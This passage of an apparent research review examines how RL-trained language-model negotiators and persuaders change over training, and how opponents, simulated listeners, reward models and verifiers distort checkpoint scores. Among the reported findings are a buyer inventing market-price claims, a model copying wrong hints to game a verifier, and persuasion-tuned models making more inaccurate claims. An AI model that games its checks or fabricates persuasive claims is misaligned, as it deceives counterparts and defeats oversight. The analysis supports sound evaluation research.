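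The cologne negotiation is not clear evidence of persuasion either. The seller answered the $10 offer by volunteering that it could not go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. It refused $25 and asked for $35, then accepted $30, exactly the minimum it had named. A fixed script that opens at $10 and later offers whatever minimum the seller names would have got the same price. Wording may still have helped, since the seller mentioned both its profit and the buyer's claim that it could go no higher in its private reasoning before accepting.

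To separate the two explanations, experimenters could keep the buyer's prices and replace its talk with a neutral sentence, or keep the talk and change the prices. Liu and colleagues report no such test. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that would make the test easier, because it sends binding offers separately from free messages. In its tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, effective strategies used a series of offers to charge different counterparts different prices. The sequence of prices is therefore a serious alternative explanation to persuasive language, although the tournament is not evidence about this particular buyer.

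The best evidence for Liu and colleagues' view comes from negotiations with sellers that were not used in the buyer's training. One was GPT-5.4, and the others were Qwen3-30B again, with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role.

| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 buyer | Deal rate, trained buyer | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 buyer |
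|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40.0% | 6.6% |

Two cells each have two values because the main text and the appendix differ. With the insulting seller, the trained buyer earned about four times as much as GPT-5.4 according to the main text, but about twice as much according to the appendix.

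These results are good evidence that the buyer learned more than the habits of one seller. The strongest support for persuasion comes from the unyielding seller, with whom the untrained buyer closed under 1% of its negotiations and the trained buyer closed 40%. A low opening offer can hardly explain why a stubborn seller would agree more often, but well-timed concessions could. The tests used only the finished version of the trained buyer, so they cannot show that the skill appeared after step 30. "Lower openings without fewer deals" would describe the last phase just as well as "advanced persuasion", without assuming a cause.

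### A seller with three buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same group, trained the seller instead of the buyer. Qwen3-30B was trained for 72 steps to sell one item to one of three buyers. The seller talks to each buyer privately and has seven messages in total, with at most three per buyer, so it cannot negotiate fully with everyone. One buyer's budget is 40% to 55% of the list price, another's is 65% to 80%, and the richest buyer's is 100% to 115%. The seller does not know which is which, and all three must open at 25% to 30% of the list price. The buyers are all copies of the trained buyer from the earlier study, frozen at step 60, so changes in the seller's curves cannot come from the buyers learning.

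A deal at price P earns (P − C) / (L − C), capped at 1, where C is the seller's cost and L is the list price. Ending without a deal earns 0. Offering or accepting a price below cost, breaking the message format, or writing to a buyer who has left earns −1.

In one example, the item is a stroller organiser with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller wrote only to the buyer with the highest opening offer and accepted $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the full list price. Two barely changed their offers, but the third raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50. The seller accepted, for a reward of 0.85.

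Liu and colleagues again divide the run into phases:

| Steps | Main changes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Negotiations ending in a below-cost violation: 25% → 0.5% | −0.27 → 0 |
| 12–30 | Deal rate: 46% → 62%; buyers contacted: 2.30 → 2.05 | 0 → 0.07 |
| 30–72 | Surplus share: about 0.15 → 0.68; deals made with the richest buyer: 56% → 97%; buyers contacted: 2.05 → 2.55 | 0.07 → 0.55 |

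The number of buyers contacted is the non-monotonic curve here. It fell while the seller was learning to close deals, because the seller concentrated its messages on buyers who were close to agreeing, and rose again once the seller was holding out for higher prices. The dip does not indicate that the seller lost an ability, because contacting buyers is a tendency and not a skill in itself. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, another model in the comparison, contacted 2.94 of the three buyers on average, but only 38% of its deals were with the richest one.

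### How the reward sets the order of the phases

The seller's phases follow the levels of its reward. At the start, about a quarter of its negotiations ended with a reward of −1. Turning all of these into failed negotiations worth 0 raises the average reward by 0.25, close to the gain in the first 12 training steps. The seller could make this gain without finding good deals, just by no longer naming prices below its cost.

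At first, closing more deals added much less to the reward. With a surplus share of about 0.07, 16 more deals per 100 negotiations raise the average reward by only 0.16 × 0.07 = 0.011. The largest gain, from better prices, came last. The order of the phases therefore depended on what the seller could learn from comparing the rollouts it was already producing, rather than on the total possible gain.

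In a group of eight rollouts, for example, two might end in violations, three without a deal and three in deals worth 0.05. Under the basic GRPO formula, each violation then has an advantage of −1.73, each failed negotiation +0.52 and each deal +0.63. The update strongly discourages violations but hardly distinguishes deals from failed negotiations. If the violations stop and the group contains three deals and five failed negotiations, each deal has an advantage of +1.29 and each failed negotiation −0.77, although a deal is still worth only 0.05. The difference between the two outcomes grows from 0.11 to 2.07 because the formula divides by a much smaller standard deviation. The seller's training used a variant called CISPO, so these numbers illustrate the effect but are not its actual updates.

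Getting high prices was harder to learn because the untrained seller rarely tried. In the example, it asked for $22 and then $20, when the list price was $34.99. If a policy never holds out for the list price, training has no successful attempts to reinforce. The first attempts to hold out would also often have ended without a deal, since these buyers had learned to resist.

This account predicts that the first two phases should overlap or even change places if the penalty for a violation were 0.05 instead of a full point, which a further run could test. If the order did change, it would reflect the design of the reward as much as any natural order in learning to sell. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the phases as distinct capabilities that the seller must master in turn.

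The rise in deals with the richest buyer also depends partly on the set-up. The middle buyer can never pay more than 80% of the list price. For the stroller organiser, that is $27.99, or a surplus share of 0.57, so any deal above this level must be with the richest buyer. The seller ended training with an average share of 0.68, and prices that high lead almost automatically to a high proportion of such deals. Liu and colleagues argue that the seller works out who is richest from how the buyers respond, but a simpler policy of asking everyone for the list price and waiting would sort the buyers in much the same way.

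They also tested the seller with five buyers whose budgets could overlap and whose opening offers were free. The seller made 71% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69% while contacting only 1.1 buyers on average, because the richest buyer made the highest opening offer in 64% of cases. The trained seller still earned the highest reward, 0.540, because it captured 0.770 of the room on its deals. The next best model, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, earned 0.400. It closed 95% of its negotiations, compared with 71% for the trained seller, but captured only 0.421 of the room. The trained seller's gain in prices carried over to the new market much better than its advantage in finding the richest buyer.

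Liu and colleagues also tested late checkpoints of the original buyer by filling the five places with copies from steps 50, 60 and 70, and averaged the results over 13 different sellers. Between steps 50 and 60, the buyer's opening offer fell from 0.368 to 0.310 of the list price. Its surplus share on closed deals rose from 0.636 to 0.683, but the proportion of buyers who got the item fell from 22.3% to 11.2%. By step 70, the opening offer had risen to 0.353 and the proportion to 14.0%. The deal rate with the seller used in training, by contrast, had been steady during the last phase.

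These percentages are not comparable with the earlier deal rates, because the five buyers were competing for one item, which made a low offer riskier than in a private negotiation. But they show the same trade-off at a stage when the training curve suggested that the buyer had overcome it.

The single-item seller's deal rate rose steeply between steps 12 and 30, the same steps in which the original buyer's fell and recovered. An agent can therefore learn to negotiate without a dip in its deal rate. Whether a dip occurs seems to depend on how the policy behaves at the start of training and on which change in behavior increases its reward first.

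In some markets, a seller can earn more by turning down early deals. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a selling agent that had several similar products and faced buyers who would each take at most one. An early sale removes both the product and a buyer who might have paid more for another one, so accepting an offer that looks good in isolation can reduce the seller's total profit.

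### Concessions after imitation and after reinforcement learning

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole stages of training, whereas the studies so far follow one reinforcement-learning run step by step. Its method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter model on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, with rewards that depend only on the outcome. In one task, the model buys a second-hand item listed on Craigslist. It first imitated example negotiations and then trained with PPO. The table gives the buyer's average offers on a scale where 0 is its private target price, 1 is the listing price and negative numbers are below the target.

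| Checkpoint | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +0.04 | +0.35 | +0.41 | +0.45 | 3% |
| After imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 71% |
| After PPO | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | +0.01 | 78% |

For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, these average first offers correspond to about $212, $129 and $111. Imitation introduced the low opening offer, and PPO lowered it further. PPO had a larger effect on the second offer, which fell from −0.30 to −0.73. By the fourth offer, both trained checkpoints were close to the target. The columns for later offers include only negotiations that lasted that long, so the sample changes here too.

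PPO alone did not improve the untrained model on this task, which Hua and colleagues attribute to how rarely it opened with a low offer. The 30-billion-parameter buyer did learn to open low from reinforcement learning, without any examples to imitate. The two studies differ in model size, training method and task, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but they show that not every model will go through the first phase of the larger buyer's run.

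The buyer's language also changed. The untrained model revealed its target price in 53% of its messages, compared with 1% after imitation. References to market prices rose from 4% to 30%. The model had no information about the market and invented some of these references, much as the hotel agent claimed price cuts that its dialogue did not support. Firm wording, such as a final offer, stayed at 3% after imitation and rose to 23% after PPO. Polite wording fell from 53% to 15%, then rose back to 51%. Because PPO changed both the prices and the wording, this study also cannot show which change led to the better deals.

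Imitation training made excessive concessions more common in a camping game in which two players divide food, water and firewood. The untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games, the imitation-trained model in 29.4% and the PPO-trained model in 13.6%. For this game, the main recipe started PPO from the untrained model and used the imitation-trained model only for comparison. The three figures therefore come from two separate branches of training and do not show one model getting worse and then recovering.

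A scheduling task shows another trade-off between agreement and quality. After training on it, the share of cases in which the model arranged a meeting fell from 92% to 74%. But the share in which it got its user's best available time rose from 16% to 38%, and the share that ended with a time of no value or no meeting fell from 63% to 35%. The earlier figures come from a model trained on a different task, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the starting point. A curve of meetings arranged would show a decline, even though the model had become more useful to the person it represented.

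Hua and colleagues also trained a single model on all six tasks in turn, and its Craigslist score was non-monotonic. The score was 0.614 after training on scheduling, fell to 0.517 after the camping game and 0.489 after another game about dividing items, then rose to 0.544 after training on Craigslist itself and 0.570 by the end. Unlike the buyer's dip, this one arose because training on one task interfered with performance on another. Its size is uncertain because the researchers chose each stage's checkpoint by its scores on a small validation set, which tends to favour checkpoints that scored well there by chance. The first score of 0.614 is higher than the 0.583 of the model trained only on Craigslist, so chance may have inflated it and exaggerated the later fall.

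### One training run each

The buyer study, the multi-buyer study and SocialRL do not report repeating any training run with a different seed. The buyer's standard errors come from repeated negotiations with the same finished model, and the margins in SocialRL come from repeated evaluations of the same checkpoints. Both show how precisely the researchers measured each model, but not how much the results would differ if the training were repeated.

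The gap matters more for the phases than for the final results. The buyer's surplus share rose from 0.239 to 0.839, and a different seed is unlikely to undo a change of that size. It could much more easily shift or remove the eight-step dip in deal rate. For instance, a buyer trained with another seed might lower its opening offers more slowly and learn to make good concessions before it lost many deals, so its deal rate might never dip. The phase boundaries at steps 12, 20 and 30 come from reading the curves of one run, without a statistical test.

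## Scores that depend on the opponent, the listener or the reward model

The trained buyer earned far less with the unyielding seller than with the seller it trained with, so a negotiation score depends on both the agent and its counterpart. Persuasion scores likewise depend on the listener.

Let v(a, b) be the average payoff of agent a with counterpart b. If both change during training, from a₁ and b₁ to a₂ and b₂, the change in the score has two parts:

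v(a₂, b₂) − v(a₁, b₁) = [v(a₂, b₂) − v(a₁, b₂)] + [v(a₁, b₂) − v(a₁, b₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of training the agent, measured with the new counterpart. The second is the effect of the new counterpart on an unchanged agent. Suppose a buyer captures 0.50 of the bargaining room from an early seller and later captures 0.40 from an improved seller. If the early buyer would have captured only 0.30 from the later seller, training improved the buyer by 0.10 against that seller, even though its recorded score fell by 0.10. Testers can detect this only by playing the old checkpoint against the new opponent, and an ordinary training curve doesn't include that result.

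An opponent can change an agent's behavior as well as its score. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another, but they defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that tended to defect.

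In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found a large gap between a GRPO-trained model's scores against two opponents. In each of 50 rounds, a seeker and a hider each choose between two options. The seeker earns 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. After 600 updates, the model averaged +38.3 as seeker (about 44 wins in 50 rounds) against an opponent that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. As hider against GPT-5.4, it averaged −17.5 (about 16 wins). Xie and colleagues had no matching results from before training, so the low score doesn't show that training made the model worse against GPT-5.4. But a curve plotted against the simple opponent alone would have been very misleading about the model's general skill.

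### Checkpoints that beat one another in a circle

Three hypothetical checkpoints play rock-paper-scissors. The first always plays rock, the second paper and the third scissors. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The table gives the payoff of the checkpoint in each row.

| | Against first | Against second | Against third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (rock) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Second (paper) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
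| Third (scissors) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the first three checkpoints of a run play rock, paper and scissors, in that order. Each beats the one before it, but the third loses to the first. If training continues in the same way, the fourth will play rock again. The run will then be back where it started, even though each checkpoint's win over the previous one looks like steady progress.

Using a single fixed opponent wouldn't solve the problem either, because the shape of the curve depends on which opponent is chosen. Against rock, the three checkpoints score 0, +1 and −1, a rise followed by a fall. Against paper, they score −1, 0 and +1, a steady rise. Against an opponent that chooses at random, all three average 0, so the curve is flat.

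The full table shows whether training has produced general progress, a cycle or a general decline. If training brings general progress, every later checkpoint beats every earlier one. In a cycle, a later checkpoint beats the one just before it but loses to an older one. A checkpoint that has become weaker in general loses to both.

Negotiation comparisons need to balance roles and first moves, because the two roles differ and the first speaker may have an advantage. *PieArena* (2026), a tournament of negotiating models, has every pair play both role assignments. Each assignment is played six times, with the first move split equally between the two models. The tournament compares different models, but the same protocol would work for checkpoints. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, each with two role assignments, so a full table would take 540 negotiations per scenario.

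Testing against a fixed panel of opponents takes less computation. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton players, tests saved checkpoints against 30 earlier versions, with 200 rallies for each combination. It warns that a policy can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint that wins 47% against an older one may be no weaker. The results for each opponent also need to stay separate because an average can hide a loss to one of them, as in the rock-paper-scissors table, where every row averages 0.

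### Hide-and-seek and cycles in games

In the best-known example of phases created by a changing opponent, OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Neither team earned a reward directly for using the boxes or ramps.

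| New strategy | Team | Approximate number of games |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps away | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on top of boxes into forts | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box first | Hiders | Later still |

The hiders' and seekers' rewards are opposites, so when the seekers discover a successful strategy, the hiders' reward falls even if the hiders play exactly as well as before. The hiders' reward can therefore dip when the seekers learn to use ramps, although the hiders still know how to build a fort. The hiders' reward also kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

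Baker and colleagues considered reward an insufficient measure for this reason. They identified the phases from behaviour, such as how far the ramps moved and how many boxes were locked, and plotted three training runs with different seeds. This is firmer evidence for phases than a change of slope in one score. The sequence still depended on the environment, and fewer of the stages appeared when the layout had less random variation.

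The researchers also tested policies from each phase on separate tasks. Performance on navigation tasks that require memory improved over training, while performance on tasks such as building from a plan had no clear relation to the phase. The ability to keep count of hidden boxes seemed to come and go. For the counting test, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a small readout on its internal state, so the test measured what information the network held, whether or not the policy used it in play. A fixed test like this gives better evidence of a lost ability than the game reward, which also depends on opponents that change between checkpoints.

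Hide-and-seek does not show that the strategies formed a cycle, since each team's counter-strategies could add to what it already knew. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies when cycles arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The paper proposes that real games have both a transitive part, which reflects general skill, and a cyclic part. Cycles are rare among the worst and best strategies and most common in between, which gives the shape of a spinning top.

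The dependence on the opponent can partly be proved. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before the result is settled. Then for any table of wins, draws and losses between 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce those results. Each strategy uses its early moves to identify itself, and the two players then play out the result the table assigns to that pair. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next.

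These strategies are contrived, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also examined nine real games and found the spinning-top shape in them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to bargaining, where a failed deal can hurt both sides. Still, two negotiators in conversation have plenty of chances to react to each other's style before they agree on a price, and cycles seem most likely among checkpoints from the middle of training.

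Training against many opponents makes a policy less likely to cycle between strategies. A policy whose only opponent plays rock can win by switching to paper. If it must beat every opponent in a pool of rock, paper and scissors, switching moves is not enough, and it has to find a more skilled strategy. No such strategy exists in pure rock-paper-scissors, but one may exist in a game of skill.

### Self-play between language models

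In self-play, a model trains against itself, so the opponent changes with every update. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. For comparison, it trained other models against fixed opponents, including Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

| Training step | Self-play model, against itself 16 steps earlier | Model trained against Gemini, against Gemini |
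|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

The self-play column is almost flat, but the model could still have improved a lot. Suppose each version beats the one from 16 steps earlier 52% of the time, and skill is fully transitive. The odds of winning are then 0.52/0.48 = 1.083 for one interval, and over the 24 intervals up to step 384 they multiply to about 6.8, so the final model would beat the first about 87% of the time. If the wins came from a rock-paper-scissors cycle instead, the total improvement could be zero. Playing step 384 directly against step 16 would distinguish the two cases.

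Self-play can also hide a decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues normally compare each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its average on general reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%. The same policy played both sides, so a decline like this affects both players and may leave the win rate at 50%.

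Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of one opponent's fixed habits. The win rate alone can't establish this, since a player that was really improving would also win more often. Their better evidence is that training against fixed opponents raised scores on reasoning tests less than self-play did.

A fixed opponent can also be too weak to separate good players from bad ones. The researchers trained a specialist for each of the three games and tested all three on a dice game that none had trained on. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but only 1.1% against the other two specialists. All three scored between 97.6% and 98.8% against Gemini, so a curve based on that opponent could have shown almost no further progress.

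In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to negotiate through self-play and tested them during training against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini-2.0. The players trade five kinds of resource that each side values differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins. As a 4-billion-parameter model trained, its reward rose and its games grew longer, but its win rate against Gemini-2.0 collapsed. Wins and losses cancel out when a model plays itself, so the rise in reward presumably came from something else, such as following the required format more reliably.

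They trace the problem to results that became too predictable. Their measure of variety is

H = −(1/log 3) Σ p log p,

summed over the proportions of wins, draws and losses. It is 1 if the three are equally common and 0 if every game ends the same way. A split of 90%, 5% and 5% gives 0.36. Once one role always wins, each game's reward equals the average for that role and learning stops, as with a silent group in GRPO.

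Their remedy, DEPT, detects when the average reward has stopped changing and the results have become less varied, then strengthens the learning signal from rare outcomes. The table gives win rates in the trading game.

| Model | Against GPT-5.1 | Against Gemini-2.5 | Against Gemini-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| SPIRAL's method | 15.1% | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| DEPT | 17.8% | 36.5% | 43.7% |

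Both methods beat the untrained model by a wide margin, so the earlier collapse does not necessarily mean that the negotiator ended up worse than it began. DEPT's lead over SPIRAL's method is 29 percentage points against Gemini-2.0 but under 3 against GPT-5.1, so researchers who tested against only one of these opponents could see either a large gain or a small one.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

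Even a fixed reward model can cause over-optimisation, in which the predicted score keeps rising while true quality levels off and may then fall. The model's predictions are most reliable for answers like those in the preference pairs it was trained on. Early in training, the answers it scores highly are mostly better ones, so predicted score and true quality rise together. But it also scores some answers highly by mistake, and training makes these more likely too because it optimises only the score. As real improvements become harder to find, these mistakes account for more of each gain in the score.

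In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then trained a policy with PPO to raise the proxy's score, and scored the policy with the gold model at each stage of training.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers y, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the answer. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

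R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is zero for the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve turns down where its slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1).

At this point the gold reward is βd*. It falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the start. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24 and moves out to d = 6.4.

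The formula also gives a rough idea of a checkpoint curve. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL grew approximately with the square of the training step, so d grew approximately in line with the step. In the example with β = 0.4, the gold reward stays within a tenth of its peak from d = 3 to d = 6.5. Someone reading the curve might divide it into a rapid rise, a plateau and a decline, although a single smooth formula produces all three. (The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.)

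Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, then a higher proxy score still implies higher expected quality. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. A decline requires another cause, such as answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

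Later work broadly supports the shape, but not necessarily the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Gao's formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. It is therefore hard to predict where a persuasion run with a new reward model will peak.

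### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

Fixed rules can cause the same problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked a language model with half a billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to stated rules. The verifier, the program that computes the reward, checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward for an incorrect answer.

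The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, with five seeds. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. On average across the five seeds, the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct answers fell, so one unlucky run does not explain the result.

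Moya and colleagues work out when the two curves separate. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is C = p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

dC/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt.

The first term is the gain from more accepted answers, and the second is the loss from a growing share of errors among them. Correctness falls when the second is larger. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the error share among accepted answers rises from 50% to 70%, correctness drops from 30% to 24%. The reward curve rises by 20 points over the same period and does not show the drop.

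Whether correctness falls at all can depend on the starting model. In a simpler simulated task, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted answers. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The training rule was the same each time, so a peak in correctness midway through training can come from the model's initial mix of good and bad behaviors, without the start of a new learning phase.

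The errors can reinforce themselves because the verifier rewards them as much as correct answers. The more common they are among accepted answers, the more they contribute to the next update. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the decline from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and rewards would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. It would need some independent information about which answers are right.

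This information does not have to cover every answer. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% correct, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them. The model could therefore learn the task, despite its low score under ordinary GRPO. A test without the hint would help show whether the GRPO model could no longer apply the rules, or still could but copied instead.

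In persuasion, a judge that cannot check facts may reward unsupported claims like the hotel agent's about price cuts, much as this verifier rewards a copied hint.

### How well simulated listeners stand in for people

A persuader trained with a simulated listener both argues with that listener and gets its reward from it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how closely such listeners resemble people. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Each pair had one reply that had persuaded the poster and one that had not. Eight language models then took the poster's role and judged each reply separately.

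The models disagreed with the real posters in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Even the highest value, from GPT-5.5, is only slight agreement. The models agreed much more with one another than with people, so they may share the same mistakes. This makes a second language model a weak check on a persuader trained with the first.

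Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models acting as simulated listeners. Confident wording helped with people but had no clear effect on the models. A persuader trained with simulated listeners could therefore learn to stay close to the listener's words, and its score could rise while it became less persuasive to people.

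Chen and colleagues tested single replies, and a poster who did not mark a reply may have overlooked it, so the study probably understates how well the models recognise good arguments. It does not test a listener that reports its attitude after each turn, as *ToMAP*'s does. All eight models were harder to persuade when told to judge as outside observers rather than as the poster. If the listener's instructions changed in this way between two checkpoints, the persuader would appear to have lost skill.

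*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) proposes a simulated listener whose beliefs are easier to inspect. The listener breaks each message into separate claims, updates a network of linked beliefs, and describes the updated beliefs in words. The study also ran dialogues with people, 171 in all, and language models shifted participants' views more than control conversations did, in both text and speech. If the simulated belief changes match human ones, tracing them claim by claim would make it easier to see why a checkpoint's score had moved.

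### Persuasion measured on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on human listeners, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

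The study tested two ways of training for persuasion. In one, open-weight Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. In the other, a reward model learned to predict changes in belief from 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the Llama models generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model selected the one it rated most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

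The decline in accuracy looks more like a by-product of packing in information than the reason people were persuaded. The more persuasive models made more factual claims of every kind, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A persuasion curve alone would not show the decline in accuracy, so accuracy needs a separate curve.

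This study did not test successive checkpoints, because choosing among replies leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The optimisation was also mild. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, choosing the best of n answers moves the output a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.6 for 12 candidates and 2.0 for 20. Gao and colleagues went up to about 10, with 60,000 candidates. The human study therefore gives little indication of whether much stronger optimisation would eventually make replies less persuasive.

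The study came closest to comparing checkpoints when it compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published all the differences in their training, and we can't tell from two versions whether scores dipped in between.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared finished models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses. They also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers. This is strong evidence of what current models can do in text, but the study did not track any of them through training.

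When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against the unrestricted AI fell from 4.1 points to zero. A model's persuasion score therefore depends heavily on how much it may write. If later checkpoints write longer messages, a test with no length limit could show rising persuasion even if each argument is no better than before.

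Fliggy's field test with real hotels likewise used only a finished agent. To test a claimed phase on people, researchers could randomly assign participants to checkpoints from before, during and after it, keeping the issues, instructions and length limit the same. They could then give the same conversations to the judge model or simulated listener used in training. If people and the simulated listener are both less persuaded at the same checkpoint, the dip is probably a real change in the persuader. If only the simulated score falls, the dip probably comes from the simulated listener. If the simulated score rises while the agent persuades people less, training has gone past the point where its reward was useful.

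Such a test would need many participants. The 4.6-point lead over elite debaters has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1, with 1,030 conversations on the debaters' side. That is precise enough to compare AI with experts, but not to detect a one-point dip between neighbouring checkpoints. Narrowing the interval from ±1.5 points to ±0.5 would take about nine times as many conversations, so it would make sense to use cheaper tests to choose a few checkpoints, then run the human experiment only on those.

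## Controlled experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Puzzles, code and mathematics problems require no opponent or listener, and a program checks every answer by the same rule at every checkpoint. A lower score therefore cannot come from a tougher seller or a stricter judge. Checking also takes little compute, so researchers can give the starting model hundreds of attempts at each problem and find out whether a skill that appears during training was missing at first or only rare. The studies of persuasion and negotiation mostly left that question open.

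### Rare successes and pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all problems in a test. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. An ability that looks absent in an ordinary test can therefore be easy to find with enough attempts.

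Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

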